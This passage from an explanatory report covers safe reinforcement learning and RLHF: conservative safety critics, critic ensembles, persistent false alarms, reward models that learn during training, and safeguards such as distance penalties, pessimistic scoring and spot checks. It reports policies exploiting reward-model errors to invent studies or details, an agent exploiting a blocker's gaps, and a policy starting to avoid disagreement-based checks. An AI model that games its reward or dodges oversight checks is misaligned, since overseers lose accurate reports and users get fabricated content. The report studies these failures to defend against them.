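E_records is an average over the recorded actions, and E_policy is an average over the actions the current policy would choose in the same states. The squared term keeps the critic's estimates close to their target, which is the failure signal plus the discounted risk from the next state, much as in Recovery RL. The bracketed term pushes estimates down for recorded actions and up for actions the current policy favours, and α sets how strongly.

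If the critic stored a separate number for every action, one round of training would add α × (p/q − 1) to an action's estimated risk, where p is how often the current policy chooses the action in a given state and q is how often the action appears in the records. Suppose sharp turns make up 20% of the records but the policy now chooses them 60% of the time. With α at 0.05, the estimated risk of a sharp turn rises by 0.05 × (3 − 1), or 10 percentage points. As the robot makes more sharp turns, their share of the records approaches the rate at which the policy chooses them, and the addition shrinks to zero.

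The estimate for gentle turns falls by 2.5 points in the same round, because the records contain more of them than the policy now chooses. The critic therefore overestimates risk on average across the policy's choices, but it can underestimate the risk of a particular action. The addition depends only on proportions, so it is the same whether the records contain two sharp turns or two thousand, as long as sharp turns make up the same share of the records. It measures how far the policy has moved from its data, which is related to uncertainty but not the same.

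### The threshold for blocking

As in the method of Srinivasan and colleagues, the critic filters the policy's proposed actions, and if none passes, the system takes the one with the lowest estimate. Here the system draws up to 100 actions and runs the first whose estimate is at or below a threshold ε. The threshold is

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V)

where χ is the failure rate that the designer allows per episode, V is the rate measured in the previous round, and γ is the discount on later failures. With a γ of 0.99, the factor 1 − γ divides the unused part of the allowance by 100, roughly the number of steps that the discount takes into account. If χ is 0.10, the threshold changes as follows:

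| Failure rate in the last round (V) | Threshold (ε) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 |
| 0.04 | 0.0006 |
| 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| 0.10 | 0 |

With a recent failure rate of 4%, an action passes only if its estimated chance of leading to failure is at most 0.06%, even though the designer allows failure in 10% of episodes. The theory only requires a limit on how much an action adds to the policy's usual risk, but the algorithm applies the same limit to the action's total risk, which is stricter. Early in training, a neural network's errors are probably much larger than 0.06 percentage points, so the agent may often take the action with the lowest estimated risk, whatever the exact threshold.

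The algorithm starts with V equal to χ, so the first threshold is 0. An untrained critic rarely gives a score of zero or less, so the agent usually takes whichever sampled action the critic ranks safest.

### What the ranking is worth before the first failure

At the start, the ranking depends on the network's random starting values and is unrelated to danger. If one in ten sampled actions is dangerous, the lowest-scoring action is also dangerous about one time in ten, so the agent is no safer than without a critic.

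Before the first failure, the ranking is only slightly informative, because every failure signal so far is 0 and training pulls all the estimates towards zero. The remaining differences come partly from the pessimistic term, which favours actions that are common in the records. The agent therefore tends to repeat actions it has already taken without failing. This is useful when a robot starts with safe behaviour, like the simulated walking robot in the experiments, which the researchers first trained to stand still.

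Overestimating danger is less useful where harm builds up slowly. In the navigation tasks, the agent fails only after spending 25 steps of an episode inside traps. Until the first such failure, the critic has no evidence against driving through a trap, so 24 steps in one look as safe as 24 steps on open ground. In a variant of the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead penalized every step in a trap, so the critic could learn about danger before a failure. They describe this as a strictly easier problem. A developer who can measure near misses, such as a wobbling stack, should therefore record them from the start.

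### Limiting each policy update

The critic learns from states that earlier policies reached, so its estimates could be badly wrong for a policy that behaves very differently. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore limit how much each update can change the policy. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. They cap the average divergence over states at 0.01. For a policy that chooses between two actions equally often, this permits a shift to about 57% and 43%.

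The update also gives predicted risk an adjustable weight, much as Liu and colleagues do with cost when they have no safe policy. If the system cannot find a small enough step in 20 attempts, it keeps the old policy.

### The bound on failures

The paper's main theorem limits the failure rate of the new policy after each update. With high probability, this rate is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε_C/(1 − γ)²

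The bound starts from the allowed rate χ. The term ζ covers the error in measuring V, since a few lucky episodes can make a policy look safer than it is. This term shrinks as the number of samples grows. Δ is the average amount by which the critic overstates the extra risk of the policy's actions. It lowers the bound because an action that passes with an overstated risk is safer than its estimate.

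The last term allows for the change in policy. It grows with δ, the limit on each update, and with ε_C, the largest average change in risk that the new policy's choices could cause in any one state. Nobody can calculate ε_C before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues use its highest possible value, 2.

With their settings, the last term is √0.02 × 0.99 × 2/0.0001, or about 2,800. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if the critic's overestimate cancels almost all of this. That would require Δ to be greater than 28, but Δ cannot exceed 2 if every estimate lies between 0 and 1. Even if ε_C were only 0.001, the last term would still be 1.4. Reducing the term from 2,800 to 0.01 through smaller updates alone would require a δ about 80 billion times smaller, and the policy would hardly learn.

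The theorem therefore gives no usable limit for the system in the experiments, though it correctly shows that more samples, smaller updates and a more pessimistic critic help. Another theorem states that total failures grow only with the square root of the number of steps if the designer keeps lowering χ, but its proof relies on the same cancellation. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also acknowledge that the agent breaks the theory's conditions early in training, when it acts even though no action passes the threshold.

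### What happened in simulation

The evidence for the method comes mainly from its experiments, which used five simulated tasks:

- a simple point-like agent crossing a maze without dying in traps
- a car doing the same
- a robot arm pushing an upright block without toppling it
- the same arm pushing a block without leaving a marked area
- a four-legged robot walking without falling

Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared their critic with four other methods. The first was ordinary reinforcement learning with no protection, and the second added a penalty of 10 for each failure. The third was constrained policy optimization, a standard safe learning method that limits the expected amount of unsafe behavior under each new policy. The fourth used a group of 20 critics, adapted from a system that learns when to return a robot to its starting position.

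The conservative critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. Constrained policy optimization and the group of critics also eventually brought average failures close to zero, but the conservative critic did so much earlier. The timing matters more here than the final failure rate. However, the 50% is a best case, and each result comes from only four runs.

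The agent still failed sometimes when the researchers set χ to zero. They accept this because the agent learns about danger only from the failure signal. Without earlier data, it has to fail a few times, like the simpler learner of Castellano and colleagues. Average failures dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. If a tenth of those episodes had ended in failure, a real robot would have fallen 50 times. A stricter χ led to fewer failures but slower learning.

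Performance was almost the same with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5. This makes the method easy to tune, but it is surprising if the overestimate caused the improvement, since the push was 100 times stronger at 5 than at 0.05. Some of the benefit may come from choosing the lowest-scoring of many actions and from keeping updates small. Testing the method with α at zero would help settle this.

### Several critics instead of one

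Another way to find out where data are thin is to train several critics from different random starting values. They tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree where they have to guess. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, add this disagreement to the estimated cost:

upper estimate = mean + k × standard deviation

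They use four critics and set k to 2. The table applies the formula to three invented critics that estimate the risk of a turn, with a limit of 0.10:

| Situation | Critics' scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Upper estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little data | 0.02, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.109 | Block |
| More data | 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.066 | Allow |
| Shared mistake (true risk 0.30) | 0.008, 0.010, 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.013 | Allow |

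With little data, the overseer blocks the turn even though every critic scores it below the limit. With more data, the critics' scores move closer together, and the overseer allows the turn even though their mean has not changed.

In the last row, the critics' estimates are nearly identical and far too low, so their disagreement adds almost nothing. This can easily happen because all the critics learn from the same records. If the records contain no failures, every critic learns to rate everything as safe. A wrong label or a camera that cannot see the top of a stack skews all their estimates in the same way. A larger k would not help, because even 20 standard deviations would raise the estimate only to about 0.04.

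Disagreement usually preceded mistakes in Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' cart simulation, but the uncertainty measure gave no warning in Cai and colleagues' simulated drive. Disagreement is therefore a useful reason to block an action, but agreement is weak evidence that the action is safe.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the highest score from four critics. In the first row of the table, this rule would give 0.09 and allow the turn. The paper presents the rule as a heuristic that makes underestimates less likely, which seems to describe both formulas accurately.

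Guo and colleagues explain why estimating cost requires more caution than estimating reward. A reward critic can lead to good choices even if all its values are wrong, as long as it ranks the actions correctly, but a cost critic has to be right about whether an action is within the limit. Choosing the lowest of several noisy cost estimates also tends to select one that is too low. This also happens when an agent takes the action with the lowest estimated cost out of 100, which is a good reason to make the critic pessimistic.

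The method learns only from recorded data, and it uses the upper estimate to decide whether the next training step should raise reward, reduce cost or balance the two. On four simulated movement tasks, it was the only one of seven methods to stay within the cost limit every time. However, the method also keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour and trains its critics to overestimate cost, so these results do not show how much the ensemble contributed.

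The comparison also shows that pessimism can greatly reduce reward. CPQ, an earlier method that treats unfamiliar actions as highly unsafe, stayed within the limit on three of the four tasks. On one of those three, a walking task, it earned a normalised reward of only 0.08, compared with 0.74 for Guo and colleagues' method.

### Why a false alarm can persist

An overseer can go on wrongly blocking a harmless action indefinitely, because a blocked action produces no data to show that it was safe. If the overseer wrongly allows a dangerous action, the resulting failure provides data that correct the mistake.

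Suppose an overseer estimates the risk of each turn a robot makes as failures divided by tries, and after 12 tries it starts blocking any turn whose estimate is above 5%. A turn with a true risk of 1% has about an 11% chance of failing at least once in its first 12 tries. Its estimate is then at least 8.3%, so the overseer blocks it, and the estimate stays too high because the robot never tries the turn again. A turn with a true risk of 20% has about a 7% chance of passing all 12 tries. In that case the robot keeps making the turn and fails after another five tries on average. The estimate then rises above the limit and the overseer blocks the turn.

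*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) notes that researchers call this one-sided feedback, or "apple tasting". Someone who throws away a suspicious apple never finds out whether it was good. The same problem affects lending, fraud detection and spam filters. A bank sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) finds that a model in this position may never correct its wrong rejections, even if it keeps receiving feedback on the cases it accepts.

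A conservative critic can reinforce its own false alarms. When it blocks a safe action, that action stays out of the records, and if the policy keeps proposing it, the next round of training raises its estimated risk again. Training stops raising the estimate once the policy no longer proposes the action, but by then the agent has given up a safe option. If the critic overestimates risk everywhere, it blocks every action. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore stop after 100 sampled actions. Srinivasan and colleagues had a similar problem with an early critic that rejected most safe actions.

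*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small grid world with two routes to a goal. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard is there. The long route always has a cost of 4. The agent has to keep its cost within 5 even in the worst 5% of cases, so it should take the long route.

A standard cautious agent often took neither route, even though McCarthy and colleagues had placed a small reward in a corner to draw agents towards the long one. They attribute this to the agent overestimating the long route's cost and not exploring enough to correct the estimate. Their alternative explores optimistically, assuming a higher reward and a lower cost where its critics disagree, but the policy it is learning remains cautious.

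| Chance of a guard | Runs that found the long route, cautious exploration | Runs that found it, optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10% | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

This shows that better exploration can correct the problem, at least in a small grid. But McCarthy and colleagues say their method does not guarantee safety during training. An agent that assumes the best about unfamiliar actions loses the protection that pessimism was meant to provide, so the method is better suited to a simulator than to a warehouse.

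### Exploring within a limit

Other researchers try to keep the optimism while limiting its harm. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) let the agent seek out uncertain actions but adjust how far it may depart from its current policy, to control unsafe behavior during training. They report that this worked in simulated movement, navigation and driving tasks.

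*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a stronger safeguard, because its agent can fall back on a safe policy. The method, SOOPER, trains several models to predict what each action will do. It then adds the disagreement among their predictions to the predicted danger of every future step, so an action can be rated dangerous because of where it may lead.

The agent adds its cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking its next action and then following the safe policy. If the total reaches the limit, the safe policy takes over. For example, if the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4, the agent may take an action with an estimated cost of 5 but not one with an estimated cost of 7 (ignoring the discount on later costs).

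At first, this rule may exclude the best policy even if that policy is safe. SOOPER therefore rewards the agent for visiting states where the models disagree, even if those states seem to offer little task reward. The new data improve the models' predictions for similar states just beyond the explored area, so the pessimistic costs there fall and the agent is allowed to go further. When the agent trains in episodes simulated by the models, each episode ends when the safe policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what the safe policy would earn from there. The agent therefore benefits from finding a better route that never triggers the takeover.

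Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER keeps every episode within the limit with high probability and that its regret grows sublinearly. The proof assumes that a policy known to be safe is available and that the models' uncertainty estimates cover the truth, which fails if all the models are wrong in the same way. In five simulated tasks where the safe policy came from a slightly different environment, SOOPER was the only method tested that stayed within the limit throughout training on every task. On a real remote-controlled car driving round three tyres, it roughly doubled the safe policy's reward across five repeated experiments and also stayed within the limit.

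This is probably the best of these remedies for a developer who has a safe policy, because it lets the agent investigate uncertain actions while the guard stays in place. It works only where nearby states behave alike. If a false alarm is about an action unlike any the agent is allowed to try, the agent will still never correct it.

### Checking what the overseer blocks

Developers can also deliberately collect outcomes for rejected cases. In *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024), an institution uses its classifier only for kinds of cases whose outcomes it has seen often enough. All other cases go into an exploration set with its own decision rule until enough outcomes are available. The method also caps the share of wrong acceptances among the cases the classifier decides.

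An overseer could do something similar by letting through a small random share of the actions it would otherwise block. In the earlier low-threshold example, the overseer blocked 100,088 actions, of which 98 were dangerous. Releasing 1% of them at random would show the outcomes of about 1,000 actions, about one of them dangerous. That may be worthwhile if the danger is a dropped box, but if someone could be injured, the robot should try those actions in a simulator or an empty aisle instead.

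People can often correct a false alarm without running the action. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker learned from a person's judgement of each proposed action, so a person could label a blocked action as easily as an allowed one. With a safety classifier, staff can usually read a blocked request without putting anyone at risk, and doing so takes only their time. False alarms should therefore be much easier to correct in a classifier than in a robot's safety critic, if someone regularly reads a random sample of the blocked requests.

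Labels collected in advance reduce the problem from the start. In the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave every method 1,000 recorded steps, each labeled unsafe if the car was in a trap and safe otherwise. All the methods then failed less often, and the conservative critic's failures fell significantly. A person can label 1,000 steps in less than an hour at three seconds each, so a developer should collect these labels before the robot first moves.

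## Reward models that are still learning during training

A safety critic allows or blocks actions, but a reward model's scores determine which outputs the policy produces more often. In many training runs the policy and reward model learn together, so the policy is trained on scores from a reward model that is still learning.

### Fitting scores to human choices

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, because people find it hard to give consistent absolute ratings. The standard formula turns two scores into a prediction of which output a person will choose:

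P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores, and only the difference between them affects the prediction. Equal scores predict an even split, a difference of 1 predicts that the person picks the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%.

Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log P over the choices people made. If the model gave 73% to the output that the person chose, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose the other output, the loss is 1.31, and training shifts the scores more than in the first case.

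Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this to video clips of one or two seconds, adding up the scores of every step in a clip. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the choice is clear. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to pick the best of four texts, which puts four terms in the denominator instead of two.

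The policy then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It saves a lot of human time. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward model scored the rest.

### Errors that attract the policy

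A reward model's errors become more frequent during training because the policy gets higher reward for producing outputs that the model overrates. By contrast, a safety classifier that misses one harmful request in a hundred will keep missing about one in a hundred until the requests change.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a chatbot's replies cites an invented study, and the reward model scores these replies 3 points above all the others. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the policy that training aims at when it includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

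π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here ρ(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the new probability, and β is the strength of the penalty. The invented studies become more common as the penalty gets weaker:

| Penalty strength (β) | Share of replies that cite an invented study |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 99% |

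The reward model is equally accurate in every row. The Road Runner agent exploited the Blocker's gaps in a similar way, but only because dying happened to earn it points, whereas a reward model directly awards points for the outputs it overrates.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured this with small language models from the Qwen and Llama families. They trained policies against two reward models, one from each family, that were both 79.8% accurate on comparisons left out of their training. They then asked the policies about some 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist, and put 300 ordinary factual questions to them:

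| Policy | Reward model | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | None yet | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen model favoured confident detail, so policies trained with it made things up. The Llama model favoured signs of diligence, so policies trained with it explained how to look up an answer without giving one. A developer who knew only that both models were 79.8% accurate could not have predicted either result.

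One error in the same experiment did not grow. Both reward models scored answers that repeated a user's mistake about the same as answers that did not. The policies already tended to repeat such mistakes, and training barely changed this tendency. Like a classifier's miss, this kind of error is neither corrected nor rewarded. Errors are most dangerous when the reward model scores the bad output higher than the good one.

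Wang and colleagues also estimated how much of the policies' improvement was real, using two larger reward models as the standard of true quality. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality. Quality levelled off but did not collapse, which they attribute to the distance penalty.

### Labels before any policy training

The first safeguard is to collect some human choices before the policy starts learning. Christiano and colleagues began by asking people to compare clips from an untrained policy, which acted at random. They collected 500 of about 5,500 comparisons this way for the Atari games, and 175 of 700 for the simulated robots.

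In the Atari games they also trained the reward model for 200 passes over these first labels before the policy began to learn, because the policy might otherwise have irreversibly learned bad behaviour from an untrained reward model. An untrained network's scores are arbitrary but consistent, so a policy can settle on whatever behaviour happens to score well. People would then see only that behaviour, and the reward model could not learn from their comparisons what was better.

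These first labels are quick to collect. People took three to five seconds per comparison, so 500 take about half an hour. But they cover only the clumsy behaviour of a policy early in training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies, because the reward model had captured only part of the task. Early labels therefore give the policy a reasonable start, but people have to keep labelling as it improves.

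### Making training wait for labels

Christiano and colleagues collected labels quickly at first and then more slowly. In the Atari games, the target rate fell to about half its initial value after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. The actual rate could differ from the target because contractors worked at uneven rates and the policy kept learning whether or not the labels arrived.

Ziegler and colleagues made the policy wait. Before episode n of training, in which the policy writes one text and receives a score, the system must have at least

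l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/T)²)

labels, where N₀ is the number collected before training, N is the final number and T is the planned number of episodes. If there are fewer, training pauses until more arrive. They used 2 million episodes. With N₀ = 5,000 and N = 20,000, the requirement grows like this:

| Share of training completed | Labels required | New labels in that quarter |
|---|---|---|
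| 0% | 5,000 | |
| 25% | 11,563 | 6,563 |
| 50% | 16,250 | 4,687 |
| 75% | 19,063 | 2,813 |
| 100% | 20,000 | 937 |

If the labellers have delivered only 14,000 labels by the midpoint, the policy stops learning until they supply another 2,250. This keeps the policy from training for long against an outdated reward model when labelling is slow. The system also retrains the reward model 19 times during the run, evenly spaced by number of labels. In this example, that means one retraining for roughly every 750 to 800 new labels, so the last quarter of the run gets only one or two. The schedule is sensible if the policy changes most at the start, but it gives little protection against bad behaviour that first appears near the end.

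Continued labelling helped on some tasks but not others. When the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, 5,000 labels collected in advance worked as well as 5,000 collected throughout training. For summaries, where both methods used 60,000 labels, people preferred the policy trained with continued labelling about 65% of the time. That evidence is fairly weak, because results varied a lot between runs. On one of the two summary tasks, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time.

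Collecting labels during training also made their quality harder to control. By the time the labelling company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The finished policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% to 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers used copying as a quick check of accuracy. Scheduling new labels throughout training keeps the reward model up to date with the labellers' judgments, but it can't correct a mistake they share.

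They recommended working in batches instead: collect labels, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four such rounds on a small language model, with a larger reward model in place of human labellers. The gap between the reward model's score and true quality shrank over the rounds but never closed, and most methods improved little after the third. Keeping the labels from every round worked much better than using only the newest. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was most robust, because policies that carried on from the previous round often kept faults they had learned early on.

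### Penalising distance from the starting model

The third safeguard keeps the policy close to the model it started from, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. Ziegler and colleagues train the policy on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

The penalty grows as the policy makes an output more likely than the starting model did. Suppose training raises the probability of a summary from one in a million to one in a thousand. The logarithm of that 1,000-fold increase is 6.9, so with β at 0.1, the value used for news articles, the penalty is 0.69. Ziegler and colleagues scale the scores to have a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's outputs, so the summary has to score about 0.7 standard deviations higher to offset the penalty. The average of this logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues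 used to limit each update of a robot's policy.

Without the penalty, the policy in one experiment produced meaningless strings of repeated words that scored well. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a typical pattern from earlier research, in which training against a fixed reward model improves true quality for a while and then often reduces it. The penalty can stop the policy before quality declines. In single runs by Wang and colleagues, quality fell by 0.067 standard deviations from its peak with β at 0.001, but by at most 0.007 with β at 0.01 or 0.05.

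The penalty is crude because it discourages all unfamiliar outputs, including good ones, instead of only those the reward model scores wrongly. It also does little about the reward model's errors on outputs close to the starting model's. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, invented details were already common before training, so a policy could produce them more often without moving far from the starting model.

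### Scoring pessimistically

A pessimistic reward model gives low scores to outputs whose quality the human labels do not support, much as a cautious safety critic uses an upper estimate of risk. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, present a method called PET that adds this caution after ordinary reward-model training. It adjusts the reward model to minimise

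(average score of the best-scoring outputs − average score of reference outputs) + λ × (prediction loss on human choices)

For each prompt, the system generates up to about 64 outputs and picks the one that the reward model scores highest. Training lowers that output's score relative to a reference output's. If the human labels support the high score, lowering it makes the model's predictions worse, so the second term of the training objective counteracts the decrease. Without that support, the score falls. The weight λ, which was 10 in the experiments, sets how strongly the labels count.

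Xu and colleagues then trained policies to write summaries and had a larger language model compare these with summaries written by people:

| Reward model | Wins with distance penalty | Wins without it | Distance from starting model without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

They conclude that a policy trained on the pessimistic scores needs no distance penalty, and the table supports this for their task. Removing the penalty ruined the policy trained on ordinary scores but improved the one trained with PET, which still wrote good summaries despite ending up very far from its starting model. However, its 40.8% is hardly better than the 40.2% achieved with ordinary scores and a penalty. The main benefit is that the developer no longer has to choose the right penalty.

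The experiments used billion-parameter models and a fixed set of labels. The proof assumes that the labels cover the outputs of a good policy, and its bound on lost quality shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. In the early period, there are few labels and nobody has yet seen what a good policy produces, so the assumption is hardest to meet and the bound is loosest. PET is therefore a promising addition to early labelling, but it can't replace it.

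### How joint training goes wrong

When the policy and the reward model train together, each determines what the other learns from. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes how this can make errors permanent. The outputs that people compare come to contain more of the features that the reward model overrates and lose the ones it underrates. If the reward model scores short replies too low, the policy stops writing them, so labellers have no short replies to compare and the score is never corrected. A false alarm about a robot's action persists in the same way if the robot never tries that action again.

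A reward model that overrates a feature can be just as hard to correct once the policy's outputs lose their variety. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. Suppose the policy apologises in every reply. Both replies in each comparison then get the same unearned bonus, which cancels out because the logistic formula uses only the difference in scores. People could label thousands of these pairs without teaching the reward model that apologies are overrated. A developer can avoid this by including some outputs from the starting model in the comparisons. The paper's own remedy is to give the reward model information about the policy's internal activity, so that the scores adapt as the policy changes.

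Loss of variety can also produce a bad reward model that goes unnoticed because the policy trained with it performs well. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze finished reward models and used them to train new policies from scratch. In a simulated running task, they varied the original policy's training from 1 to 8 million steps while keeping the number of simulated human choices fixed. With more training, the original policy did better but the new policy did worse. The labels had become concentrated on good running, so the reward model probably had little guidance for a new policy that could barely move. In a small grid world, almost half the new policies trained with a single reward model did much worse than the originals, but averaging five reward models fixed the problem. These are toy tasks, but they give a good reason not to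 judge a reward model only by the policy trained alongside it.

Retraining the reward model does not always stop the policy from exploiting its errors. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show mathematically that each output earns a score now and also changes the scores the reward model will give after retraining. Standard training ignores the second effect, so the policy can exploit an error and produce data that reinforce it, which they call alignment collapse. In a simulated task with a known best answer, a policy trained the standard way first approached that answer and then drifted away.

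The correction adds the missing effect to the reward, which discourages outputs that the reward model currently overrates. Calculating it properly requires knowing the true preferences. A simpler version lowers the reward for outputs whose scores fell when the reward model was last retrained. In tests with a language model of about a billion parameters, the version with access to true preferences won 63% of its decided comparisons against standard training. The simpler version won 55%, with almost half the comparisons tied, so its practical benefit is small.

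Wolf and colleagues found that repeated rounds improved reward models, which seems to conflict with this result. The difference may be due to the set-up, since their best method kept all the old labels, whereas the simulated task kept only the latest 50 examples. Gauthier and colleagues also found collapse especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true preferences. Developers should therefore keep old labels and use a reward model with spare capacity before trying a more complicated correction.

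### Faster learning from fewer labels

Fully online training updates the reward model and the policy after every small batch of choices. This keeps the labels closest to the current policy, but it has been unstable. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier online methods improved for some number of batches and then got sharply worse. Developers could go back to a version from before the collapse or use smaller updates, but both led to weaker policies.

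Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind prevented the collapse with a small change to their basic update. The basic update gives each response a push of p − ½, where p is the reward model's probability that the response beats the other one in its pair. A response with a p of 0.7 gets a push of +0.2, and the other gets −0.2. The change, called an "affirmative nudge", adds a small positive number ε to both pushes. With an ε of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15.

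They show that this works but do not explain the original collapse. One plausible cause is that making a bad response less likely does not specify what should replace it. After many such updates, the policy may put more probability on text that nobody has judged. The nudge weakens those updates and strengthens the ones towards responses the policy already gives. It makes training steadier but does not make the reward model more accurate.

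The method also penalises the policy for moving away from a moving average of its recent versions, rather than from the starting model. This limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can get from the starting model, which is reasonable while fresh labels keep arriving but risky if they stop.

To get more from each label, the system generates 16 responses to a prompt and requests a label for the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagree most. Christiano and colleagues had tried a similar rule with three networks and found that it worsened performance on some tasks. The full method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match standard training with 200,000. If each label takes a person a minute, that is about 330 hours of work instead of 3,300, so the reward model could become useful much sooner.

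The paper also projects that a million choices would match a billion under standard training, a 1,000-fold gain. This projection extends fitted curves well beyond the 200,000 training prompts, so it is much less certain than the tenfold gain. All the choices came from a simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger language model. The simulator answers at once and follows the logistic formula exactly. Real people take time to answer and don't follow the formula exactly, and Ziegler and colleagues' labellers agreed on the best of four texts less than half the time. The gain with human labellers is probably smaller, though even a threefold gain would be useful.

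### Spot checks during training

A developer can also check some of the policy's outputs directly. Wang and colleagues replaced the reward model's score with the true score on a random share of outputs, and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had overrated the output by too much. They compared frequent checks with small penalties and rare checks with large ones, keeping the average penalty the same. Raising the share of checked outputs from 2% to 20% increased the policy's win rate by about 4 percentage points. Rare checks with severe penalties were barely better than no checks.

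They also tried checking only outputs on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed cut-off. This worked no better per check than random selection. Slightly more outputs than expected also fell just below the cut-off, an early sign that the policy was learning to avoid the checks. Random checks are safer because they have no cut-off for the policy to learn.

A run of this size produces about 307,000 outputs, so checking 2% of them takes about 6,000 judgements and checking 20% takes about 61,000. A large reward model supplied the true scores in the experiment, but people would struggle to make that many careful judgements.

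### When outputs reach real users

In most of these experiments, the policy's outputs go only to the reward model and paid labellers, so a bad output wastes some training or upsets a labeller. If a company trained its chatbot on live conversations, the same outputs would go to customers, and most of the safeguards would do little to protect them.

Early labels, label schedules and pessimistic scores all improve what the policy learns on average, but none of them screens replies before customers read them. Pausing training to collect labels stops the policy from getting worse, but the current version keeps answering customers. Spot checks could find a harmful pattern in the replies sooner, though usually after some customers had seen it.

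The distance penalty gives users some direct protection if the starting model was safe, because it discourages replies that the starting model would almost never give. But it still allows large changes. In their sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for an average distance of 10, at which the policy's typical output is about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the starting model. A reply that the starting model gave once in a million times could then appear about once in 45. PET's policy reached a distance of 114. This did no harm to its summaries, but at that distance, safety tests of the starting model would be very weak evidence about the trained one.

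Users need protection that works even when the reward model is wrong. The company can keep serving an older, tested model while the new one trains, or put a separate safety classifier between the policy and users. It also needs a way to stop training quickly, as an accident in Ziegler and colleagues' work shows. A change to their code reversed the sign of the reward, and the same bug reversed the sign of the distance penalty, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon produced nothing else, however innocent the prompt. They were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

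A more accurate reward model would not have helped, because the policy was now learning to produce whatever the reward model scored lowest. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any labeller stop the training, just as any worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to halt the production line. This would be easy to add, and labellers are often the first to see what a policy has started to do.

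## Restricting new models while their safeguards are unfinished

A model is sometimes ready for use before its safety classifiers are. The developer can then give it only to a few trusted users, release it with whole subjects blocked, or delay its use inside the company. Anthropic did all three in 2026 and published fairly detailed accounts of how they went.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

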